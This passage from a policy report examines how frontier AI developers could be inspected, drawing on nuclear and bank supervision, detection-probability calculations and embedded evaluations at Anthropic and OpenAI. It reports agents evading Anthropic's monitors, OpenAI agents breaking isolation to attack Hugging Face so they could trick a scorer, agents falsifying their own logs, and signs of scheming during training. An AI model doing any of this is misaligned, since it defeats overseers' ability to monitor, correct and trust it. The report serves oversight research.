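AISI has more money but is also under strain. Koopman reported that several of its staff had taken stress leave and received counseling as AI advanced faster.

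CAISSI has also stopped publishing its reports on how particular AI systems perform, so outsiders cannot see what its tests of current models have found. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. CAISSI still publishes work on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on November 24, invites comments until February 22 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves a person's performance at a task.

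Jake Taylor, who set up the American center and now runs an AI company, argues that this is the wrong way round. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wrote that the capacity to check AI systems is falling behind their abilities, and called for public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. However, developers can train their models to pass public benchmarks. Publishing a summary of the scores after a model's release avoids most of that problem, because developers can learn little from it about the test questions.

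### What a test of a near-final model shows about internal use

Pre-release tests are most informative about what a model is able to do. If CAISSI removes the safeguards from a launch-ready model and finds that it cannot break into a well-defended network, the less capable versions that the company's staff used in earlier months probably could not either. This inference can fail if the developer trained the ability out of the model shortly before launch, or if the testers had too little time to elicit it. If the model can break in, the finding comes late, because staff may have been using a model with that ability for weeks or months.

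A model's inclinations, such as its willingness to deceive or disobey, are harder to infer. They can change between an early draft and the version a company sells, because the last stages of training aim to change the model's behavior. A well-behaved final model is therefore weak evidence that its earlier drafts behaved well. The framework makes this problem worse by steering companies toward models that are nearly ready to launch. That makes sense for protecting the public, who will use the final version, but a company's own engineers and agents use the drafts.

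Government testers also run the model in their own environment, without the wide permissions it may have inside the company. AISI's simulated laboratory is the best published attempt to narrow this gap. Its findings would be more useful if the company had to show AISI the real permissions and instructions of its internal agents, so that the simulation could copy them. AISI would then be examining the organization as well as testing the model.

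Some models never go through government testing, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had no plan to release. Under the executive order, OpenAI could have asked the NSA whether such a model was above the threshold. But the government's access runs for up to 30 days before a planned release, and a model with no planned release has no date to count from. On October 9 the president's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Straits Times. Such a report could alert officials to an internal prototype, but only after an incident.

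## Resident inspectors and continuous supervision

Tests tied to a release date miss models that a company never plans to release. One remedy is to assign officials to monitor the company year-round. People who propose this often picture a nuclear inspector with a desk at the power plant, which combines two separate ideas. A resident inspector is a government employee stationed at a company's site for months or years, with standing access to it. Continuous supervision is oversight by officials assigned to one company who have ongoing rights to its information, whether or not they work on site.

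In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Michael Bennett distinguishes resident inspection from continuous supervision. Supervisors can demand almost any information and decide for themselves what to do about it. They are continuous if they receive information often and look for more between reports, and dedicated if the same people stay with one company long enough to know it well. Bennett treats residence as an extreme form of dedication and as a practical choice. Inspectors have to see a reactor's physical processes in person, whereas supervisors can follow most of a bank's business remotely. British bank regulators tend not to post staff permanently in banks, while the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency does.

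### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects American nuclear plants. Its predecessor first posted inspectors at plants in 1974, as a trial. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* reports that there were twenty such inspectors in 1978. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 sped up the expansion, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors. Each plant now has at least two. In December 2022 the NRC had about 150 resident inspectors, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

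Their rights come with the plant's license. The regulation 10 C.F.R. 50.70, which the legal publisher FindLaw reproduces, requires a license holder to:

- open its records, premises, activities and nuclear materials to inspection
- provide a rent-free private office with full access to the plant
- give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the security and safety rules
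- make sure that nobody on its staff announces an inspector's arrival or presence, unless the inspector asks for this

A resident inspector doesn't need to book or justify a visit. Nonresident inspectors have weaker rights in some parts of a plant. NRC's *HPPOS-164* records a legal opinion that a plant could require them to have an escort in vital, radiation and contamination areas.

On a typical day, a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook and watches them work. The inspector also walks through parts of the plant, observes tests and repairs, and asks employees whether they have safety concerns. The inspector regularly reads the plant's corrective action documents to see whether the company has found and fixed its own problems. The inspector raises any significant problem with the plant's operators and, where necessary, with NRC managers, who may consider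 enforcement. After an accident or malfunction, resident inspectors give the NRC its first evaluation.

Resident inspectors are not on site around the clock. The NRC's manual for certain fuel plants, *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), allows a site with a single resident to go up to ten consecutive working days without coverage. Inspectors must spend at least 50 hours a year at the site on weekends, on holidays or between about 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. on weeknights, and must avoid a predictable pattern. A year contains roughly 4,300 such hours, so the minimum covers a little over 1% of them. For the rest, inspectors rely on records and on what people tell them afterward.

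The NRC also limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, to keep inspectors from growing too close to the companies. The limit was seven years until September 2025, when the commission raised it to ten because it was struggling to fill the posts, according to a memo by its secretary, Safford (2025), *Staff Requirements*.

The number of resident inspectors is a poor measure of how much inspection takes place. In March 2026 the NRC announced changes that it estimated would cut baseline inspection hours by 38% while keeping at least two residents at every plant.

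### Examiners at large banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, supervises national banks. Its main examination power is 12 U.S.C. 481, under which the comptroller appoints examiners, who must examine every national bank as often as the comptroller thinks necessary. Before 1980, the statute required two examinations a year, with some room to waive one.

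An examiner may investigate "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. If a bank has not acted on the resulting recommendations within 120 days, the comptroller may publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice. A bank risks losing its franchise if one of its affiliates refuses to give an examiner information. Banks pay for the system through assessments, so the OCC does not depend on Congress for its examiners' salaries.

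The statute does not mention stationing examiners at banks. The OCC chose to do so at the largest ones, and an older edition of its handbook explains that their vast operations call for examiners who work there full-time. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted about 720 examiners in the OCC's large-bank unit as of March 2018.

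In 2014, the Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people supervising each of the eight most important companies that own banks, according to Bennett. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and reading these takes up most of the team's time. The team also meets people at every level of the bank, from business specialists to board members, and might ask how a manager "got comfortable" with a decision. Most of this work checks whether the bank manages its risks properly, and the bank remains responsible for them. The team examines the underlying data when a question is especially important or the bank's account looks incomplete or misleading.

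Some monitoring is automated. FINRA, a private body that the securities industry funds and a federal regulator oversees, uses algorithms to screen reports of all transactions in US securities markets for signs of manipulation. This works only on standardized data, so it can't pick up a worrying remark in a meeting. Bennett expects AI supervisors to combine automated feeds from a company's own monitoring systems with people who ask questions.

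Full-time supervision has failed before. GAO lists weak federal supervision of large banks, including by the OCC, among the many causes of the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Critics blamed part of the failure on assigning each team to a single bank, because such teams missed risks arising between banks. Supervisors responded with stress tests and with "horizontal" examinations of the same issue at several banks at once.

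According to American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks*, a report commissioned by Thomas Curry, a former comptroller, recommended moving on-site examiners to a central office, especially those who had spent more than five years at one bank. The examiners would have supervised the same banks with the same powers. AI companies share suppliers, staff and research methods, so examiners who each know only one company could miss a weakness common to all of them.

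### The chance of seeing something that does not last

Continuous supervision costs more than periodic visits but gives officials a better chance of noticing short-lived problems. Suppose an inspector makes an instantaneous visit every *T* days, and a problem starts at a random point between visits and lasts *d* days. If *d* is less than *T*, the chance that a visit catches the problem is *d*/*T*.

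Suppose one visit falls on day 0 and the next on day *T*. A condition that starts between them and lasts *d* days is still present on day *T* only if it started during the last *d* days. Every starting day is equally likely, so the probability is *d*/*T*. A condition that lasts *T* days or longer is certain to overlap with a visit.

If a developer uses a new model internally for 30 days before releasing it and an inspector visits every 90 days, the chance of a visit during that period is one in three. For a six-day test run it is one in fifteen, and for the six-hour gap in the command log in the hypothetical case above it is one in 360.

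| Condition | Visit every 90 days | Visit every 30 days | Visit every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-hour logging gap | 0.3% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Six-day test run | 6.7% | 20% | 86% |
| 30 days of internal use | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Even a problem that lasts longer than the interval between inspections can go unseen for a long time. With quarterly visits, an inspector arrives an average of 45 days after the problem begins, and an AI agent can do a great deal of work in that time.

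These figures hold only if inspectors recognize every problem that occurs while they are present. If they recognize only half of those problems, every figure in the table halves, and even a permanent resident misses half.

The figures are also too pessimistic because they assume that a condition leaves no trace. If the company keeps logs for *r* days after a test run ends, and inspectors read them, the run is detectable for *d* + *r* days. Keeping logs for 30 days raises the chance of catching the six-day run from 7% to 40%, and keeping them for 84 days makes it certain. A record-keeping rule could therefore achieve more than extra visits, at much lower cost. However, the logs contain only what the company's systems captured, and an agent that can switch off a logging tool can leave a gap.

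Random timing also matters, because a company that knows the schedule can start a six-day run the day after an inspector leaves, which cuts the chance of detection to zero. If visits come at random moments, averaging one every *T* days, the chance of at least one visit during a condition lasting *d* days is 1 − e^(−*d*/*T*). With one visit a quarter on average, this gives 28% for the 30 days of internal use and 6.4% for the test run. These chances are slightly lower than with evenly spaced visits, but the company can no longer plan around the inspector. The NRC's ban on announcing inspectors serves the same purpose.

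A fuel plant may go ten working days without coverage by a resident inspector, which is long enough for an entire six-day test run. Having resident inspectors therefore does not alone guarantee that one will be present during a test.

### Four proposals for AI

Four proposals apply these ideas to AI. Wills proposes government supervisors, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose rules that apply at the company level, Leicht proposes private evaluators embedded with developers' staff, and an essay in AI Frontiers proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories.

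In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organization GovAI, Wills proposes a system modeled on bank supervision. A legislature would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. Officials would first receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results. They could then request more information about anything that worried them, read internal documents and observe meetings. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a launch, order changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a license.

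Wills mainly argues that governments do not yet know which rules to write. Supervision would let them gather evidence and build expertise first, then impose stricter requirements if the evidence justified them. It would also cover internal deployment, because supervisors could learn about abilities a company had discovered but not announced, and about how it was using its own AI tools. The plan depends on officials' judgment. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, acknowledges that supervisors wield "real power, with (at times) limited accountability".

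Wills suggests computing power as one possible trigger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that the law should cover companies rather than models. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Training it almost certainly took less computation than the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

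In another of their examples, a developer might use a regulated model internally to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model with too little computing power to cross the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is regulated too, and what happens when it discovers yet another design. A trigger based on the company's yearly spending on AI research or computing avoids these questions, because the company stays covered whatever it trains.

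Regulating the company would also let officials examine matters not specific to any one model, such as how it guards its research secrets or watches for staff who might sabotage safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on which duties the law should impose. Their argument supports supervising the company rather than individual models, but it is compatible with much lighter rules.

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes that a few people from an outside evaluation organization be present inside each developer at all times. They would read the company's internal messages, look through its logs, eat in its cafeteria and ask to speak to its executives. Leicht argues that the most important decisions, such as how to set up a training run, come long before a model is ready for release. The evaluators could contact government agencies directly but would have little power of their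 own, so officials would have to decide separately whether to intervene.

Leicht would start with a request from the White House, reasoning that companies would currently rather comply than fight, and write the arrangement into law later. Leicht admits that this leaves a great deal to whoever is in the White House. The evaluators would be private because, in Leicht's view, government staff lack enough expertise and their permanent presence would be too intrusive. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

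Some of Leicht's plan may happen without any law. In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators desks and access badges at Anthropic and to let them publish key findings without the company's editorial control (Ough 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). The main reason to want a legal basis is that the company could withdraw a voluntary invitation at any time.

The most demanding proposal is Whole-Lab Inspection, from AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), which is meant to verify an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. Each country's inspectors would have physical access to the other's frontier developers, plus read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and data on computing use. They could use AI agents to search these records for violations, then question staff and inspect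 equipment. They would see roughly what a company's head of security sees but could not operate anything.

With that visibility, inspectors could check whether developers were following specific limits. To stop AI systems from improving themselves without human direction, they would examine the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether those jobs were research on new capabilities. They could also cap how long agents work unattended, or allow further training only in approved fields such as medicine.

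The essay proposes finding hidden laboratories by tracking chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could compare those companies' production and sales records with the computing power that known projects declare, then check further using satellite images and electricity consumption. This seems plausible for large training runs, which need many chips for a long time. A small experiment that leads to a better algorithm would be much harder to detect in the logs.

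The essay's answer on trade secrets is weaker. It argues that secrets already leak through job changes, publications and espionage, so inspectors would change little. But stealing secrets piecemeal takes time and often fails, while an inspector who can read the full code repository gets everything in it at once. The comparison with nuclear arms control does not help, because an inspector can count warheads without learning how to build one, whereas an inspector who reads a training log learns something about how to train a model.

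No government has tried Whole-Lab Inspection. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that checks able to defeat a cheating developer were not yet feasible. The essay argues in response that enough people with enough access can make up for the missing technology. That may be true of one cooperative laboratory, but it is unclear whether it would hold against a state determined to cheat.

### Objections to continuous supervision

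Flexible powers can leave companies unsure how to comply. Wills accepts this uncertainty to avoid writing rigid rules too early. Banks can at least draw on decades of earlier examinations, but the first AI companies under supervision would have none. Supervisors could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what they expect and giving written reasons for their demands, though this would gradually replace discretion with rules.

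Officials may also use their powers too aggressively or keep expanding their remit. Bennett worries that issues such as privacy and discrimination, which need other laws, would distract an AI supervisor from catastrophic risks. In banking, where supervisory priorities have also been debated, the OCC's *Bulletin 2026-41* (2026) tells examiners to put material financial risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. It also says the agency will generally give a bank the chance to fix a problem before taking enforcement action.

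An AI supervisor would find that instruction hard to follow. Bennett proposes that supervisors start with a company's risk management, as the Federal Reserve does, because auditing a process is easier than measuring a model's danger. Until someone can measure that danger reliably, examiners will mostly review policies and documentation.

Cost is a more manageable objection. Bennett calls dedicated supervision very expensive and thinks it makes sense only where accidents are extremely damaging and there are few companies to watch. By Bennett's count, the United States has 54 nuclear plants and only three to six companies at the AI frontier. Assigning a team of 15 to 20 people, the size the Federal Reserve uses, to each of the five developers with federal testing agreements would take 75 to 100 staff. At an assumed $300,000 per person, that would cost $22.5 million to $30 million a year. This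 is two to three times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing center but small compared with the cost of training frontier models. Congress could charge the companies for it, as it does with banks.

Finding staff may be harder than finding money. The NRC recruits from the Navy's nuclear program, the industry and universities, and still has difficulty filling its posts. In the memo that raised the tour limit, Safford also told staff to recruit beyond engineers and to approve up to three years of full-time telework for inspectors at the end of a tour. An AI supervisor would have to compete for staff with the companies it oversees. Wills thinks a public mission and real decision-making power would attract some talented people despite lower pay, but the recent loss of staff at the Commerce Department's testing center suggests a mission alone is not enough. Remote supervision would help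 somewhat, because candidates would not have to move.

The hardest objection is that no agreed standard exists for an AI inspector to apply. Nuclear regulators can estimate core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage a reactor's core. Banks use Value at Risk, an estimate of the loss a portfolio is unlikely to exceed over a given period. Bennett accepts that frontier AI has no equivalent, but argues that this strengthens the case for flexible supervision, because nobody can write good fixed rules about something they cannot measure.

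That is a good reason to collect information now, but a weaker reason to let officials stop a project. At a fuel plant, NRC inspectors compare operations with specific commitments in the license and safety analyses. Without such commitments, an AI inspector can offer only a professional opinion that a model looks dangerous. A company could reasonably contest that opinion, and a court might find it arbitrary.

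Developers' own safety policies could serve as a temporary standard. In the dispute over OpenAI's pause policy, for example, an inspector with access to test results and internal messages could have checked whether the company applied the policy as written. But each company would be choosing its own standard, and one that promised little could easily comply. To prevent that, legislators would have to set a minimum that every policy must meet.

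## What outside evaluators have found inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The only published evidence of what an inspector might find inside a frontier developer comes from private evaluators the companies invited. The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic's oversight of its internal agents in March 2026. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

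### Three weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic uses AI models to monitor its internal agents. The monitors read records of the agents' actions, often after the fact, and flag suspicious behavior for review. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks red-teaming part of this system, attacking it as a hostile agent might. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems, and its staff answered his questions during the exercise.

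Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses, which METR (2026) described in March and in more detail in May. He concluded that agents were sometimes able to start a "rogue internal deployment", a copy of a model that runs inside the company without supervision. But an agent would have needed facts about the monitoring that models rarely guess, and staff could easily have shut the copy down. Some agent activity was not monitored at all, and Rein found reliable ways to fool the monitors. He suspected that the system contained at least five to twenty basic weaknesses that a well-informed agent could exploit.

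Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought any single attack was much more likely to get through. If monitors catch each attack with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that they catch at least one of *n* attacks is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Suppose *q* is 25% and a model attacks eight times. The monitors then have a 90% chance of catching it at least once, but on average they miss six of the eight attacks. If the model attacked only once, they would probably miss it.

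Much of the reassurance came from the models' limits. Rein gave agents 32 ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls, half of them good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model scored 59%, when guessing would average 50%. A human researcher scored about 90% on a random sample of 12. Rein wrote that a substantial part of his confidence in the monitoring relied on "security by obscurity", because the agents did not know how the system worked. That protection will weaken as models improve or learn more about the companies that run them.

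METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic fixed one gap in coverage less than 24 hours after Rein discovered it, and had patched some of the other weaknesses by the time METR announced the exercise. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account mentions no test of how staff handle the monitors' alerts, and no procedure for a case in which Anthropic declined to fix a problem. Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, while only some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version.

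### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI in late July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI chose the period under review, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The agreement excluded the topics a regulator would probably want to start with: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how the behavior arose in training, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was adequate.

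The team first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen with a simpler search for agents that had used a particular message board. The team also received more than 70,000 messages and files from that board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check whether the data were complete, the team tried to find the agent that had sent each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

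About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% ran on the internal research prototype. Many had tasks that flaws in the test made impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway.

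Agents also researched ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. All the cases the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. This weakens the argument that good record-keeping can replace frequent visits, because inspectors who rely on logs need to know that the agents could not alter them.

The investigators could not query the prototype, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too. They also could not take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure, though OpenAI shared additional datasets several times at their request. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read in the time available, so the team delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes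 that the team missed for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The team could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. The computing cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It limited verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version contained more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI had made no other redactions important to the conclusions, apart from those noted in the report. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some judgment calls in drafting, though it stood by its findings. OpenAI drew on the team's work for its own report. After the incident, it extended its monitoring rules to cover training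 and testing in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

### Apollo's argument for evaluators who stay

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators must be present throughout development, because tests of a finished model miss too much. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo's finding that signs of scheming can appear partway through training and then disappear, as a model learns to leave its reasoning unstated or phrase it innocuously. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%, a change that an evaluator who sees only the final version cannot observe.

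Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, and that embedded evaluators would verify:

- training gave the model no incentive to subvert its developer's controls
- strong tests do not bring out such subversion
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- overseers would detect reasoning that led to it

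The claim about internal use is the hardest to verify by sampling. Suppose evaluators check *n* randomly chosen transcripts, would recognize any attempt at subversion, and find none. If a fraction *p* of all transcripts contained an attempt, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,300 clean transcripts, the evaluators could therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1 in 430 contained an attempt. That would still allow more than a million such transcripts among the 481 million Anthropic scanned after its own incidents. Evaluators would have to search all the records automatically, so their confidence would depend on how well automated monitors detect subversion, which is the subject of Apollo's last claim.

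Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight.

### GovAI's design for embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators examine a developer with employee-like access to its systems, staff and documents. In their GovAI paper, Charnock and colleagues divide the design of such an assessment into seven choices. The table compares their recommendations with what METR and Redwood Research had in practice.

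| Design choice | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July–August 2026 | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Part of the monitoring and security of internal agents | Agents' behavior in one incident | At least agent monitoring, agent permissions and security controls, and model alignment |
| Information | Substantial access to relevant systems and staff | Transcripts, messages and interviews, but no access to the main model | The same access as comparable employees; the company must give reasons for refusing a request |
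| Duration | Three weeks | Six days | Continuous |
| Timing | One-off | After an incident | Ongoing, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms | Arranged for a single exercise | OpenAI set the dates and could redact | Agreed in advance: access, security, independence and legal protection |
| Disclosure | Short post, then details two months later | Detailed report with some redactions | Detailed public reports at least quarterly |
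| Escalation | No formal procedure described | Private reports to OpenAI | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

A fixed period makes costs predictable but can end before evaluators have resolved their questions, as would have happened at OpenAI without the extra visits. In a flexible review, evaluators continue until they have enough evidence, though the company may disagree about how much is enough. Continuous assessment lets evaluators follow changes as they happen and check whether fixes work, but it requires more of the few qualified people and may bring evaluators too close to the company. To counter this, Charnock and colleagues suggest having the evaluators' colleagues who do not work at the company review the findings.

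They find unannounced visits attractive but awkward, because a company needs time to vet visitors and prepare secure devices.

The paper considers an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings. The clause might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress bad news. The final recommendations instead give evaluators editorial control. Companies also fear that a candid report could become evidence against them. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach.

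Charnock and colleagues propose eventually letting evaluators take a serious concern to a government body if the company's own oversight has failed. They accept that this may be difficult while assessments remain voluntary. Until such a channel exists, officials who relied on the quarterly reports would learn of most problems at the same time as the public.

### The chief executives' promises and what followed

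In September, Amodei pledged to give embedded evaluators ongoing access. According to the passage Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, they would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both training processes and finished models. Under Amodei's terms, the company could redact commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or third-party confidential information, but it could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavorable. Altman's promise for OpenAI followed on September 12.

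Anthropic has done more of what it promised. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six of them work in the company's offices, on its equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it can require some redactions. Anthropic has also engaged SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

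Three weeks after the October announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, describe the significant redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help rival developers. This kept to the company's terms, since Amodei had reserved an exception for commercially sensitive material, but readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning.

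Under agreements signed on November 16, OpenAI gives Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, but noted that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different promise, the one in the White House accord. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work.

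Apollo Research's four-month pilot with OpenAI tests four claims and will produce two public reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Apollo considers this right to explain the limits of its work essential.

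### Lessons for government inspectors

The assessments show that on-site access can work technically. In three weeks, one skilled person found weaknesses that Anthropic had missed, many of which would have been hard to guess without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. Government inspectors would benefit from the same access but would face the same volume of data. The OpenAI investigation used $400,000 of computing in six days, equal to 4% of CAISI's annual budget. Officials would also need AI tools to read the transcripts, and a model from the company under investigation is a poor choice for that task.

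Government inspectors may find cooperation harder to reproduce. OpenAI's researchers answered the team's questions openly during a crisis, and METR took care to preserve good relations. Employees may speak less freely to an official who can recommend penalties, especially with a company lawyer in the room. Bank examiners partly make up for this by questioning officers under oath, but this works best when the examiner already knows what to ask.

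The sample is also small and self-selected. An Anthropic employee proposed the March exercise, and OpenAI brought in investigators only after Hugging Face had made the break-in public. Google and Meta gave METR non-public information for its broader risk report, but that is not the same as allowing on-site testing. Companies that invite evaluators may be more confident in their controls than others, so the weaknesses found at Anthropic are a poor guide to conditions at other companies.

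Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence, staff and authority that the company could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. A government evaluator with legal authority would have much the same problems with staffing and social ties, because it would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

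None of the assessments shows what happens when a company refuses a request from an inspector who has the power to insist. An official with legal powers might have demanded access to OpenAI's prototype, to data from its infrastructure and to records from after July 13, when agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems. Those powers would have done little to recover the activity missing from the transcripts, because OpenAI probably no longer had a record of it either. Some of it was lost when the agents' computing environments reset.

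## Who should inspect: government staff or licensed private verifiers

Every evaluator who has worked inside Anthropic or OpenAI was there by invitation. Three bills in Congress, none of which is law, would create a legal duty instead, but they differ over who should do the inspecting. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation program and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would rely on private verifiers, which are organizations that the government licenses to check developers.

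### Government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released the text of the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican, and the bill is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argued that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

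Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's testing center could also limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

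Such limits need inspectors who stay on site, because a company could exceed a limit on development at any time, and a test of the finished model would show only the result. To catch a breach as it happened, an official would have to monitor training runs and computing use continuously, which the embedded evaluators would be in a position to do.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to stop a dangerous model, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Until then, the secretary would have no evaluators inside the companies to notice such a model.

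An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would also rely on government staff. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an evaluation program. Developers that refused to take part could not deploy their models, but a developer that cooperated could still release a model that scored badly. The ban would not cover internal use, which falls outside the bill's definition of deployment.

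### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The verifier model reached Congress in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four colleagues published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. As a concession to industry, the draft proposed preempting state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department's testing center, then known as CAISI, would have audited developers with more than $500 million in revenue, with access to their records, staff and systems (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Developers that broke the rules would have faced civil penalties and injunctions (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026).

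In July the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), describes in detail how verifiers would work.

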